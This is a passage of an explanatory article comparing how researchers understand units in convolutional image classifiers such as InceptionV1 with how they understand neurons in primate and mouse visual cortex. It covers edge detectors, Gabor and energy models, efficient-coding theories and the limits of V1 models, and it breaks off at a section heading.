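# Interpretability of convolutional networks and of the visual cortex, from edge detectors to deep layers

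## The two systems and what it means to understand a unit

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that people use mostly to recognise what a picture shows. It passes the picture through a series of layers, each computing its output from the output of the layer before, and the last layer produces a label such as "beagle" or "fire engine". The visual cortex is the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. In primates, the part of it that serves object recognition is also arranged in series, as a sequence of cortical areas. Both systems have units near the start that respond to edges. A "unit" here means either one channel of a convolutional layer or one biological neuron. Researchers understand these early units best in both systems. Their accounts of later units are less complete, and it is not obvious that the gaps are similar in the two systems or have the same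 causes.

### Convolutional networks

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer applies filters to it. A filter is a small grid of weights, often between 3 and 7 pixels on a side. At one position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant. It then does the same sum with the same weights at every other position, which is the operation that mathematicians call convolution. A step named ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows: it sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones as they are. In symbols,

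output(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, i, j) · input(c, x + i, y + j)),

where w stands for the weights, b for the constant, and the sum runs over the positions (i, j) in the filter and the channels c of the input.

A filter with positive weights in its left half and equally large negative weights in its right half is an edge detector for vertical edges of one polarity. Over a uniform grey patch, the products cancel and the output is zero. The output is high where a bright area on the left meets a dark area on the right. If the two areas are swapped, the sum is negative and ReLU sets it to zero.

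A layer has many filters, commonly 64 or more, and each produces its own grid of outputs, called a channel. Each filter in the second layer takes all the first layer's channels as input. The network learns its weights during training. It classifies labelled photographs, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can change its response, and it grows with depth. If the filters are 3 pixels wide, a first-layer unit depends on a patch 3 pixels wide. A second-layer unit takes input from a 3-by-3 block of first-layer positions, which together cover a patch 5 pixels wide. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster. Each pooling step keeps the highest of four neighbouring values, which halves the grid in each direction, so one step across it covers twice as many pixels.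 In VGG-19, a classifier with sixteen convolutional layers, the receptive field is 24 pixels wide by the fifth layer, after two rounds of pooling.

Most of the unit-by-unit work on networks concerns another classifier, InceptionV1, from 2014. Its early layers are called conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b.

### The ventral stream

Signals leave the retina through its ganglion cells, pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, and reach the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. The ventral stream, which serves object recognition, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A separate dorsal stream carries motion signals. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (2026), V1 neurons respond to local edges, V4 contains neurons tuned to the curvature of an object's boundary, and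 IT neurons respond to more complex shapes. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* notes that IT responses also distinguish objects despite changes in position, size, pose and background.

Receptive fields grow here too. Neuroscientists measure them in degrees of visual angle; a thumb held at arm's length is about two degrees wide. *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification* gives typical widths of 0.1 to 1 degree in V1, 1.4 in V2, 4.8 in V4 and 5.8 to 12 in IT. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* gives larger figures, 0.5 to 2 degrees in V1 and 10 to 30 in IT. By either set of figures, a typical IT field is more than ten times as wide as a typical V1 field.

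The anatomy of the visual cortex only partly fits the picture of a series. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, argued that the brain recognises objects at a glance through a largely feedforward cascade, though they conceded that the algorithm remained little understood. But Kreiman, in *Adventures into Terra Incognita*, a textbook chapter on the ventral stream, points out that some fibres run straight from V1 to V4, that neurons within an area connect sideways, and that when one area projects to another, the second nearly always projects back with about as many connections. A standard image classifier has only forward connections. Kreiman also warns that "layer" has a different meaning in anatomy. Each cortical area has six anatomical layers, so a network layer corresponds, if to anything, to a whole area.

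### Shared history

Convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex partly because their design drew on research into it. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in V1 and getting little response to the spots they projected. According to Kreiman, they noticed that one neuron fired each time they pushed a slide into the projector. It was responding to the moving edge of the slide. They later distinguished simple cells, which need an edge or bar at an exact position, from complex cells, which respond to the same orientation anywhere within a small region. They proposed that a simple cell adds up the signals of several LGN neurons whose receptive fields lie in a row, and that a complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions.

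Kunihiko Fukushima turned this scheme into a working model, the Neocognitron, in 1980. Its "S-cells" apply one grid of weights at every location of the image, and its "C-cells" combine neighbouring S-cells that share those weights. The output feeds another pair of such layers, and so on (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*). This is the same arrangement as convolution followed by pooling. In 1989 researchers trained a small network of this type with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. The approach became popular in 2012, when the eight-layer AlexNet far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that programs must sort into a thousand categories.

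Both systems have local receptive fields that widen with depth, but engineers copied this from the cortex, so the similarity is not evidence of anything. Lindsay concludes that a network supports claims about the brain only where it matches the brain in ways that nobody built in. The weights are the obvious place to look for such matches because training sets them, and in the first layer they become edge detectors.

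### What researchers can measure

Anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can feed it a million images and record every unit's response to each one, without noise. They can also inspect every weight, and delete a unit with a few lines of code to see what changes. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) adds that everyone can study the same network. Every group that examines unit 447 of layer mixed4c will find the same car detector, whereas neuroscientists can no longer study a neuron once the probe comes out or the animal dies.

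The first constraint on studying a neuron in the cortex is time. Kreiman writes that with a single electrode, researchers can typically keep recording from a neuron for a couple of hours, though recent efforts have tracked one for up to a year. A 5-by-5 grid of black or white pixels is far smaller than a real image, but it has 2²⁵ possible patterns, more than 33 million, and he calculates that showing each one for a tenth of a second without a break would take over five weeks.

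The sample is also small and skewed, because electrodes pick up large, active cells more easily than small or quiet ones. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019), Cadena, Denfield and colleagues isolated 262 neurons over 17 recording sessions and found 166 of them reliable enough to model. Microscopes that read neural activity from a fluorescent protein have greatly increased the number of neurons recorded, mainly in mice. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) reports on 29,608 V1 neurons from six animals, of which 14,504 responded consistently. Olah's essay puts the number of neurons in human V1 at 150 million, and Kreiman puts it at 280 million.

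The same image also produces a different response each time. Some of that variation comes from the animal's state; in mice, running speed alone strongly alters V1 activity. For nearly all recorded neurons, nobody knows which neurons send them input or how strong those connections are. The main exception is MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from mouse visual cortex with a map of the connections among the recorded cells. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used it to compare neurons on the two sides of a synapse, and found that the receiving neurons tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons that drive them. Neuroscientists can switch neurons on or off with light (optogenetics), but they cannot edit single connections nearly as freely as researchers can in an artificial network.

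### Four kinds of understanding

With such different data, a claim to "understand" a unit can mean several things, and it helps to distinguish four. *Description* states what drives the unit, such as "a vertical edge, bright on the left". *Prediction* is a numerical estimate of how strongly the unit will respond to any given image, including images not used to develop the account. *Mechanism* is how the response arises from the unit's inputs and the connections that carry them. *Use* is what later stages do with the response.

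Researchers have emphasized different criteria for understanding a unit. In *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) held that neuroscience can claim to know what the visual system does once it can predict responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural scenes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for more than prediction. When they argued that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves, they cited the images that make the units respond, and they counted as separate evidence the weights leading into those units (mechanism) and the circle and spiral detectors that take input from them (use).

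Researchers can describe what a V1 neuron responds to without agreeing on the mechanism. Neuroscientists have known for over sixty years that V1 neurons respond best to edges at particular angles, and they can measure a given neuron's preferred angle in minutes. But according to Kreiman, they still debate how far Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme accounts for that preference. Researchers can also predict a neuron's responses without having a simple description of them. Cadena and colleagues' best models of V1 neurons predicted responses better than the older edge-based models, but lacked, in their words, "a concise intuitive description".

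Predicting a network unit's responses tests understanding only when the prediction comes from something simpler than the network, such as a verbal description or a hand-built replacement for the unit. Running the network itself predicts the responses perfectly but teaches us nothing. Similarly, knowing the mechanism requires being able to say what the weights compute, not just having them all.

### Tools for studying a unit

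The oldest tool is the tuning curve, a plot of a unit's response against one property of the stimulus. To measure a neuron's tuning for orientation, an experimenter shows the same bar at a series of angles and counts the spikes (electrical pulses) the neuron fires at each. A typical V1 neuron fires most at one angle and less on either side, and a narrower peak means a more selective neuron. The same procedure works for network units. Its weakness is that the experimenter has to think of the property beforehand. Kreiman remarks that some V1 neurons might respond strongly to purple triangles with a sunflower on top, but nobody has tested this.

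Feature visualization removes the need to guess which part of a photograph a unit responds to. It starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a change in each pixel would affect the unit's response, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the response, and repeats until the response stops rising. Features appear in the final image because they made the unit respond more. This helps distinguish between features that occur together in photographs. For example, a unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting the head, one ear or just the fur. However, the procedure usually includes extra constraints to keep the image from turning into speckle, and these also shape the result.

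No one can calculate such pixel changes for a living neuron, so neuroscientists do it for a model of the neuron. Walker, Sinz and their colleagues, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), recorded over 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice while the animals viewed about 5,000 photographs. They then trained a convolutional network, usually called a digital twin, to predict the responses. For each of 150 neurons per mouse, they synthesized overnight the image that most excited the twin's version of the neuron, and over the following days they showed these most exciting inputs to the real neurons. In one mouse they compared each synthesized image with the neuron's best Gabor filter, a striped pattern that fades out from its centre and is the standard model of an edge-detecting cell. Of the 150 neurons, 131 responded more strongly to the synthesized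 image, 93 of them by a statistically significant margin.

That result shows that the images work, but not that every detail in them matters. Olah's essay raises the possibility that some of the content excites the model but makes no difference to the neuron. Relying on a single best image can also mislead. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* found that the change that most increases a retinal neuron's response can vary with the image already on display, so no one picture sums up what the cell does.

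For prediction, the standard score is noise-corrected explained variance, the share of a neuron's repeatable response variation that a model predicts. The correction matters because no model can predict noise. Experimenters estimate the noise by showing the same images several times and measuring how much the response to one image varies. If V is the total variance of the responses, N the variance due to noise and E the model's average squared error, the score is

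1 − (E − N) / (V − N).

Suppose that V is 10 and N is 7, so that the image accounts for only 3 of the 10, and that a model's error E is 8.5. Without the correction, the model explains 1 − 8.5/10, or 15% of the variance, which looks poor. With it, the score is 1 − 1.5/3, or 50%. A perfect model would still have an error of 7, and would score 100%. These proportions are realistic. The image accounted for 28.5% of the variance on average in the neurons that Cadena and colleagues kept, after they had dropped every neuron below 15%. A high score therefore applies only to neurons steady enough to pass the filter. Laboratories also use different scales. Walker and Sinz's group reported 77.8% of the best attainable correlation, which is very roughly 60% in the terms used here, because a correlation has to be squared before it can be compared with a share of variance.

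All these tools work best on a unit with one preference. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. For example, Olah and colleagues describe a unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They suspect that such units result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a direction across several units (a weighted combination of their responses).

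### Two differences

In both systems, researchers understand the early stages, with their edge detectors, better than the deep ones. They can also usually say more about how a network unit gets its response than about how a neuron does. These two differences can have different causes. Missing wiring data help explain why researchers know less about the cortex than about networks, but not why the late layers of InceptionV1 are harder to understand than the early ones, since the weights of the late layers are just as easy to look up.

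## Edge detectors in the first layers and in V1

The standard model of a simple cell in V1 is a weighted sum followed by ReLU, the same calculation that a first-layer network unit performs. The model grew out of maps that Hubel and Wiesel made by shining small lights into the receptive fields of single cells.

### Simple and complex cells

For *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from 303 cells in 40 anaesthetised cats. They mapped where in the visual field a light raised or lowered a cell's firing. In 233 of the cells, which they called simple, these excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side, with straight borders between them. Many of the simple cells had a long, narrow excitatory strip with an inhibitory region on each side, and responded best to a slit of light that just covered the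 strip. Others had only one region of each kind and responded best to an edge along the border. The effects of light added up within a region and cancelled between opposing regions, so lighting the whole receptive field evenly had almost no effect. Hubel and Wiesel could usually use a simple cell's map to predict roughly how it would respond to a new shape.

The other 70 cells, the complex ones, could not be mapped with small spots, which produced either no response or a mixed response everywhere in the field. By trial and error, Hubel and Wiesel found that one complex cell responded to a slit almost anywhere within a field three degrees across, as long as the slit was horizontal. The count of 233 simple cells may be slightly too high, because they studied 117 of them mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that some of these might have proved complex on closer study.

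In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex* (1968), Hubel and Wiesel found the same cell types in macaques, but in very different proportions. Of 272 cells, they could definitely identify only 25 as simple. Another 177 were complex, and 53 were "hypercomplex", a type that responds less when a line extends too far. They doubted that simple cells were so rare, because these cells seemed small and hard to isolate, and some electrodes had stopped short of the cortical layers where most of them lie. The monkey cells were also more selective for orientation than the cat cells. Hubel and Wiesel could specify most preferred orientations to within 5 to 10 degrees, compared with 10 to 15 degrees in the cat.

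They were surprised that only 6 of the 25 simple cells and 12 of the 177 complex cells in V1 had clear colour preferences. Most cells in the dorsal layers of the LGN increase their firing for some wavelengths and decrease it for others.

Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme starts from LGN cells, whose receptive fields are round. An "on"-centre cell fires more when light falls on a small disc and less when light falls on the ring around it, and an "off"-centre cell does the reverse. Neither has a preferred orientation. But a simple cell that adds up a row of on-centre cells responds more to a slit of light along the row, which covers all the discs, than to a slit across it, which covers only one or two. The rings together form the simple cell's inhibitory flanks, which off-centre cells in the right places could strengthen. In the same scheme, a cell that prefers an edge has on-centre inputs on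 one side of a line and off-centre inputs on the other.

In this scheme, a complex cell tolerates shifts in position because an edge anywhere in its field excites at least one of the staggered simple cells that feed it. Hubel and Wiesel pointed out that the cells required for this wiring lie close together. Cat V1 is organised in columns running from the surface to the white matter, and cells in the same column share a preferred orientation but differ somewhat in field position. But they called their wiring diagrams tentative and warned against taking them literally.

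### The simple cell as a filter

The map of a simple cell translates directly into a grid of weights, positive in the excitatory regions and negative in the inhibitory ones. Neuroscientists call the result a linear-nonlinear model:

r = max(0, Σ h(x, y) · I(x, y)).

Here r is the firing rate, I(x, y) is how much brighter or darker the image is than the background at a point, and h(x, y) is the weight at that point. The sum is the linear part. The nonlinear part sets negative sums to zero, because a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. Fuller versions also give h a time dimension, since a neuron's response depends on what was on the screen over the last fraction of a second.

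The weights of most simple cells follow a fairly regular pattern, and a Gabor function describes it with eight numbers. In the form used by Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, it is

h(x′, y′) = A · exp(−x′²/2σₓ² − y′²/2σᵧ²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ),

with

x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ,
y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ.

The cosine makes the stripes, and the exponential is a smooth bump that confines the filter to one part of the image. The bump is centred on (x₀, y₀), and σₓ and σᵧ set its width across the stripes and its length along them. The spatial frequency f is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, the angle θ rotates the whole pattern, and A sets its strength. The phase φ shifts the stripes relative to the bump. At φ = 0, an excitatory stripe sits in the middle with matching inhibitory stripes on either side,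 so the filter responds strongly to a bright line. At φ = 90°, the middle falls on the border between an excitatory and an inhibitory stripe, so the filter responds strongly to an edge.

The number of visible stripes depends on the product σₓf. When σₓf is 0.5, the weights half a cycle from the centre, in the middle of the first flank, are 61% as strong as the central peak. When it is 0.2, they are only about 4% as strong, and the filter is practically a single blob.

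To fit this formula to macaque neurons, Ringach showed them a rapid random sequence of gratings (regular patterns of stripes) with different orientations, spacings and phases. He then added the gratings together, each weighted by how strongly it tended to drive the cell, to get a map of h. The eyes have to be very still, because for a typical cell a shift of a thirtieth of a degree moves the stripes by 48° of phase. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements because of such problems. Gabor functions described the remaining 70 cells well. Jones and Palmer (1987) had reached the same conclusion in cats, calling the function a "useful and reasonably accurate description of most spatial aspects" of simple receptive fields. However, phases in the cat were spread evenly, while Ringach's macaque cells clustered around the symmetrical "line" type and the antisymmetrical "edge" type.

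The formula describes the shape of the weights but not where they come from. Azzopardi and Petkov (2012), in *A CORF computational model of a simple cell*, objected that it bypasses the LGN and fails to reproduce several properties of real simple cells. Their alternative takes its input from model LGN cells with round, centre-surround fields, much as Hubel and Wiesel had imagined. A good fit to a cell's map also does not guarantee good predictions of its responses to photographs, which are a harder test.

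### The energy model of a complex cell

No single filter of this kind can behave like a complex cell, which should respond about equally to a grating at every phase. The phase p is how far the grating's stripes have shifted relative to the filter. When the grating has the same orientation and stripe width as the filter, the weighted sum, suitably scaled, is cos p. It is 1 when the bright stripes fall on the positive weights, 0 when they straddle the borders, and −1 when they fall on the negative weights.

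Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, got around this with a pair of filters that differ only in phase, by a quarter of a cycle. If one filter gives cos p, the other gives sin p. The model squares both outputs and adds them:

cos² p + sin² p = 1.

The sum of the two filters' squared outputs is the same at every phase. Swapping light and dark shifts the grating by half a cycle, which changes the sign of both outputs but not their squares, so the model's response doesn't depend on polarity either. The model still responds much less to a grating at the wrong angle, because neither filter's stripes line up with the grating's.

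Adelson and Bergen studied motion, and their filters were slanted in time as well as in space, so they responded to one direction of movement. As a grating drifts, its phase p increases steadily. A single filter's output swings up and down, but the energy stays constant. Adelson and Bergen noted that many direction-selective complex cells also respond steadily to a drifting grating.

Laboratories use this difference to classify cells. They show a drifting grating and divide the size of the fluctuation in the cell's response at the grating's frequency by the cell's average response. The ratio is π/2, or about 1.57, for an ideal rectified filter and zero for the energy model. Ringach counted a cell as simple if its ratio was above 1.

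Two simple cells with opposite weights can together compute the square of a filter's output, even though firing rates can't be negative. One cell responds when the output is positive, the other when it is negative. If each squares its own rectified response, their sum is the full square. So the energy model needs four simple cells, at phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. This is close to Hubel and Wiesel's proposal, because moving a striped filter sideways by a quarter of a cycle has nearly the same effect as changing its phase by 90°. Doubling the contrast of the grating quadruples the energy, which differs from most accounts of firing rates. Adelson and Bergen suggested that a square root or something similar might follow, to keep the output within a reasonable range.

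### conv2d0 and conv2d1 of InceptionV1

The first layer of InceptionV1, conv2d0, has 64 filters, each 7 pixels wide. Most are Gabor filters or colour-contrast units. A colour-contrast unit responds to a change from one colour to a nearly complementary one, such as blue next to yellow. These two types dominate the first layer of vision networks generally.

The first-layer filters in InceptionV1 are messier than those in many other networks. Several of the Gabor filters have irregular stripes, and some of the colour units have uneven borders. Nobody knows for certain why, but the error corrections that backpropagation passes back from the output may have reached the earliest layers only weakly during training. InceptionV1 predates batch normalization and the Adam optimizer, which have since made deep networks much easier to train.

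The Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs, so where one filter has positive weights, the other has negative ones. Before ReLU, the second filter's output is just the first's times −1. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so with only one filter of the pair, the network would lose all the information in the negative half of that filter's output.

Some units in the next layer, conv2d1, called complex Gabors, detect an edge of a given orientation largely regardless of its exact position and of which side is dark. Each has positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs of opposite sign. The layer is a 1×1 convolution, so each unit takes input only from the 64 channels of conv2d0 at its own position, with one weight per channel. It therefore cannot combine copies of one filter at staggered positions, as in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, and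 must get different phases from different channels.

For the same grating as before, the rectified outputs of a filter and its negative add up to max(0, cos p) + max(0, −cos p) = |cos p|. A second pair, shifted by a quarter-cycle, adds |sin p|. The table compares the sum of all four outputs with a single rectified filter and with the energy model.

| Phase p of the grating | One rectified filter | Four rectified filters | Energy model |
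|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 225° | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 270° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 315° | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |

A single rectified filter outputs zero for half of all phases. The sum of all four rectified filters stays between 1 and √2 (about 1.41). This sum varies with phase, whereas the energy model's output is constant, but the network needs only addition and ReLU to compute it. Without the two negative filters, the sum would be zero between 180° and 270°. Leaving out ReLU would be worse, since any weighted sum of cos p and sin p is itself a wave that passes through zero twice per cycle.

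In the real units, unlike in this example, the inputs are seldom exactly a quarter-cycle apart, and a pooling step between conv2d0 and conv2d1 already gives some tolerance to position. But pooling does little to help a unit respond to an isolated edge of the wrong polarity, so the unit still needs the opposite-sign filter.

The rest of conv2d1 includes colour-contrast units that tolerate more variation than those of conv2d0, Gabor-like units that are less selective for orientation, and units that respond to coarser patterns. The next layer combines edges into short lines and the first small curves.

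### Why these filters

Training, not design, gave InceptionV1 its Gabor filters, so their resemblance to simple cells needs explaining. One explanation is that Gabor-like filters suit the statistics of photographs, whatever system is processing them. Two theories from the 1990s make this precise. Both assume that an image patch I is a sum of basic patterns φᵢ, each with a coefficient aᵢ that says how much of it the patch contains, plus a small error ε:

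I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y) + ε(x, y).

Many sets of patterns can do this, including single pixels and sine waves that extend over the whole patch. The theories differ in what they require of the coefficients.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996). They looked for patterns that could represent each patch with only a few coefficients far from zero. Their procedure minimises

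E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels of the patch. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active coefficients, and λ sets how much it counts relative to the error. One choice for S is the absolute value |aᵢ|. Under that penalty, a single coefficient of 1 costs 1, while two coefficients of 0.71 cost 1.42, although the sum of the squares is practically the same. The procedure therefore prefers to put the activity in one place.

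Learning alternates between two steps. The first holds the patterns fixed and finds the coefficients that minimize the combined error and penalty for each patch. The second changes the patterns slightly to reduce the error over many patches. It also limits the patterns' size, because otherwise the penalty could be lowered just by enlarging the patterns and shrinking the coefficients. Olshausen and Field started from random patterns and ended up with local, oriented, striped ones that look much like simple-cell receptive fields. Such patterns emerge because one or two of them in the right place are almost enough to represent an edge in a photograph, which would otherwise take many pixels or sine waves.

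Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski used independent component analysis, in *The "independent components" of natural scenes are edge filters* (1997). They computed each coefficient directly, with a filter wᵢ:

aᵢ = Σ wᵢ(x, y) · I(x, y),

and adjusted the filters to make the coefficients as statistically independent as possible, so that knowing one would tell you little about the others. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, because most of them lie on the same surface and have similar brightness. Removing the correlations between coefficients is not enough to fix the filters, since many different sets, including sine waves, achieve that. The stronger demand for independence led to local, oriented edge filters.

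These theories predict the exact mix of shapes less well. Ringach compared his 70 macaque receptive fields with filters that other researchers had computed under each theory. The theoretical filters have too many stripes, and they do not include the blob-like fields common in monkey V1, which are weakly tuned to orientation and respond best to coarse patterns. A different penalty or number of patterns might fit better, but both implementations he tested erred in the same direction, and the missing blobs are too common to be outliers.

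InceptionV1 was trained to label images correctly, with no explicit term for sparse or independent coefficients, yet its first layer also contains Gabor filters. This makes it harder still to credit either theory in particular, because the presence of such filters does not show which goal produced them, in a network or in V1. They may not even require a goal. *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, a post on the blog xcorr, describes a later model by Ringach in which simple cells arise because each cortical cell samples a few nearby LGN inputs. In this account, local wiring explains more of how simple cells arise, and efficient coding explains less. The efficient-coding theories are compatible with optimisation by either evolution or visual experience.

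### What is known of the wiring

Both systems first filter and rectify, then combine filters with different phases. But a channel of conv2d0 applies the same weights across the whole image, whereas each V1 neuron has its own connections and responds to one part of the visual field. The xcorr post calls weight sharing a crude approximation of cortex, especially over large distances, because resolution falls off away from the centre of gaze and V1 has disproportionately many cells tuned to lines that point towards that centre. Fukushima had already written of his Neocognitron that nobody knew whether real synapses organise themselves into identical copies.

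The larger difference is in the evidence for how a complex unit gets its response. In InceptionV1, a complex Gabor unit has 64 weights on its connections from conv2d0. Anyone can sort these weights to find the filters with the largest ones, then check whether those are Gabor filters of similar orientation and opposite sign.

Hubel and Wiesel wrote that the ideal experiment would be to determine the properties of a cortical cell and then examine the receptive fields of all its inputs one by one. The techniques of 1962 seemed "hopelessly inadequate" for that, so they argued instead from the shapes of the fields and the arrangement of the columns. They still relied on these two kinds of evidence in 1968, when they described the hierarchy from LGN to simple to complex cells as "possibly over-simplified".

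More direct tests came in the 1990s, mostly in cats. In *Specificity of monosynaptic connections from thalamus to visual cortex* (1995), R. Clay Reid and Jose-Manuel Alonso recorded from an LGN cell and a simple cell at the same time. If the simple cell tends to fire just after the LGN cell, with the short delay of a single synapse, it probably receives input from the LGN cell. Such connections were common where the centre of the LGN cell's field overlapped a region of the simple cell's field with the same sign, on with on or off with off, as the row scheme requires. In *Functional connectivity between simple cells and complex cells in cat striate cortex* (1998), Alonso and Luis Martinez applied the same method to simple and complex cells and found timing consistent with direct connections from simple cells to complex ones.

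Recording from pairs of cells shows that particular connections exist, but not the combined effect of all of a cell's inputs. David Ferster, Sooyoung Chung and Heidi Wheat came closer to measuring that combined effect in *Orientation selectivity of thalamic input to simple cells of cat visual cortex* (1996). They cooled a patch of cortex until its neurons almost stopped responding, which left the LGN as the main source of visual input. They then measured the voltage inside simple cells. The visual signals became much smaller, but their orientation tuning hardly changed.

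This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the first half of Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, since it shows that the LGN input to a simple cell is already tuned. It also shows that the LGN normally provides only part of the cell's input. The rest comes from other cortical cells, which the row scheme leaves out.

For the second half, cells on the receiving side of synapses in the MICrONS data are more tolerant than those on the sending side, which is the direction Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy predicts. But the mouse is poorly suited to testing their scheme because, as Kreiman notes, cells with different preferred orientations are mixed together in mouse V1, without the orderly columns from which Hubel and Wiesel inferred the wiring in the cat.

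## What V1 does beyond detecting edges

Neuroscientists developed the models of simple and complex cells mostly with spots, bars and gratings. The models predict responses to these stimuli well but do much worse with natural scenes. In two 2005 publications, researchers used this gap to ask how much of V1 anyone understood.

### The 85% estimate

Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who had proposed sparse coding in the 1990s, concluded in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005) that as much as 85% of V1's function was still unexplained. They multiplied the share of V1 neurons that experiments typically sample by the share of those neurons' response variance that models explain. Olshausen, in *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, gives the calculation as

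0.4 × (0.3 to 0.4) = 0.12 to 0.16,

which leaves about 85% not understood.

The 0.4 is the less certain number. Olshausen estimates in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a 2004 version of the talk, that experimenters miss 5 to 10% of neurons because their spikes are too small to detect, another 5 to 10% because they do not respond, and 50 to 60% because they rarely fire. These losses total 60 to 80%, which leaves 20 to 40% of neurons sampled, so 0.4 is the top of the range. The evidence for rare firing is indirect. Estimates of the brain's energy use imply that neurons in primate cortex average roughly one spike per second or less, yet Carandini and colleagues note that many studies report background rates well above that. This fits the known bias of electrodes towards active cells.

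The 0.3 to 0.4 figure comes from Jack Gallant's laboratory, which showed monkeys movies that imitated what a single V1 neuron would receive as the animal looked around a natural scene. A model that combined signals across orientations, stripe widths and phases predicted about 20% of the total variance in the responses. After a correction for noise, a related model predicted about 40% of the variance that any model could explain.

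Multiplying the two numbers is harsh because it counts every unsampled neuron as not understood at all. If the unsampled neurons behaved like the recorded ones, the share understood would be 30 to 40%. Under the multiplication method, however, even a perfect model of the recorded neurons would leave 60% unexplained.

Later surveys used microscopes that record whole patches of cortex, so they depended less on searching for active cells. According to Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds*, researchers at the Allen Institute for Brain Science found that fewer than 10% of 60,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex followed the textbook model. Of the rest, about two-thirds responded reliably but were more specialised than the classic models predict, and the other third did not respond reliably to any stimulus. This supports Olshausen and Field's suspicion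 that the well-studied cells are not typical, although the unreliable cells might respond to stimuli that the experiment did not include.

### Where the standard models fail

Carandini and colleagues compared models of V1 with models of earlier stages. In the retina, a linear filter followed by a fixed nonlinearity explains about 80% of the variance in a ganglion cell's response to a spot of light that flickers at random with constant contrast. They give no percentage for the LGN, where researchers had tested models on natural movies from a camera on a cat's head and on clips from Disney's *Tarzan*. A fixed linear filter predicted when an LGN neuron would fire but not how strongly, and a filter that adjusted to the scene's brightness and contrast did better. In V1, standard models explained only 35 to 40% of the explainable variance in responses during natural vision.

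These scores are not directly comparable, because a flickering spot is an easier test than a movie and only the V1 score is corrected for noise. The models' errors are more informative. Olshausen, who wrote one section of the review, pointed out that LGN models predict nearly every burst of firing and err mainly in its size, whereas V1 models miss some bursts completely and predict others that never happen. He doubted that small corrections would fix the V1 models.

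David Tolhurst, in his own section, was less worried. He described an experiment in which ferrets saw 500 photographs for a tenth of a second each. For the most predictable simple cell, a purely linear model's predictions correlated at 0.73 with the actual responses, explaining about 53% of the variance. The photograph that excited this cell most contained the kind of border expected from its map. Tolhurst thought that the nonlinearities changed how strongly simple cells respond, but not what they respond to. His evidence came from still pictures and simple cells, while Olshausen was mainly concerned with moving scenes.

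Researchers had already worked out part of what a single filter leaves out. A V1 neuron responds less to its preferred grating if a second grating appears on top of it, even one that has no visible effect on its own. David Heeger's normalization model explains this by dividing the square of a neuron's filter output by the combined activity of the neurons that cover the same part of the visual field. In a simple form,

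r = L² / (σ² + Σ Lⱼ²),

where L is the neuron's own rectified filter output, the sum includes the neuron itself and its neighbours, and σ is a constant. Suppose that σ² is 1 and that the preferred grating gives an L² of 4 and excites no other neuron. The response is 4/5, or 0.8. A second grating at right angles leaves L unchanged but excites the neighbours. If it adds 4 to the sum, the response falls to 4/9, or 0.44. The formula also makes the response level off with contrast. Doubling the contrast of the preferred grating raises L² from 4 to 16, but the response only goes from 0.8 to 0.94.

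V1 neurons are also sensitive to what surrounds the classical receptive field, the area where a stimulus alone can make the neuron fire. Carandini and colleagues knew of no simple formula for these effects. Olshausen estimated that other V1 neurons and inputs from outside the LGN account for 60 to 80% of the response variance of a neuron in layer 4, the anatomical layer that receives most of the LGN's signals. If that is right, a model that treats each neuron as an independent filter on the image will leave most of that variance unexplained.

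### How many layers V1 needs

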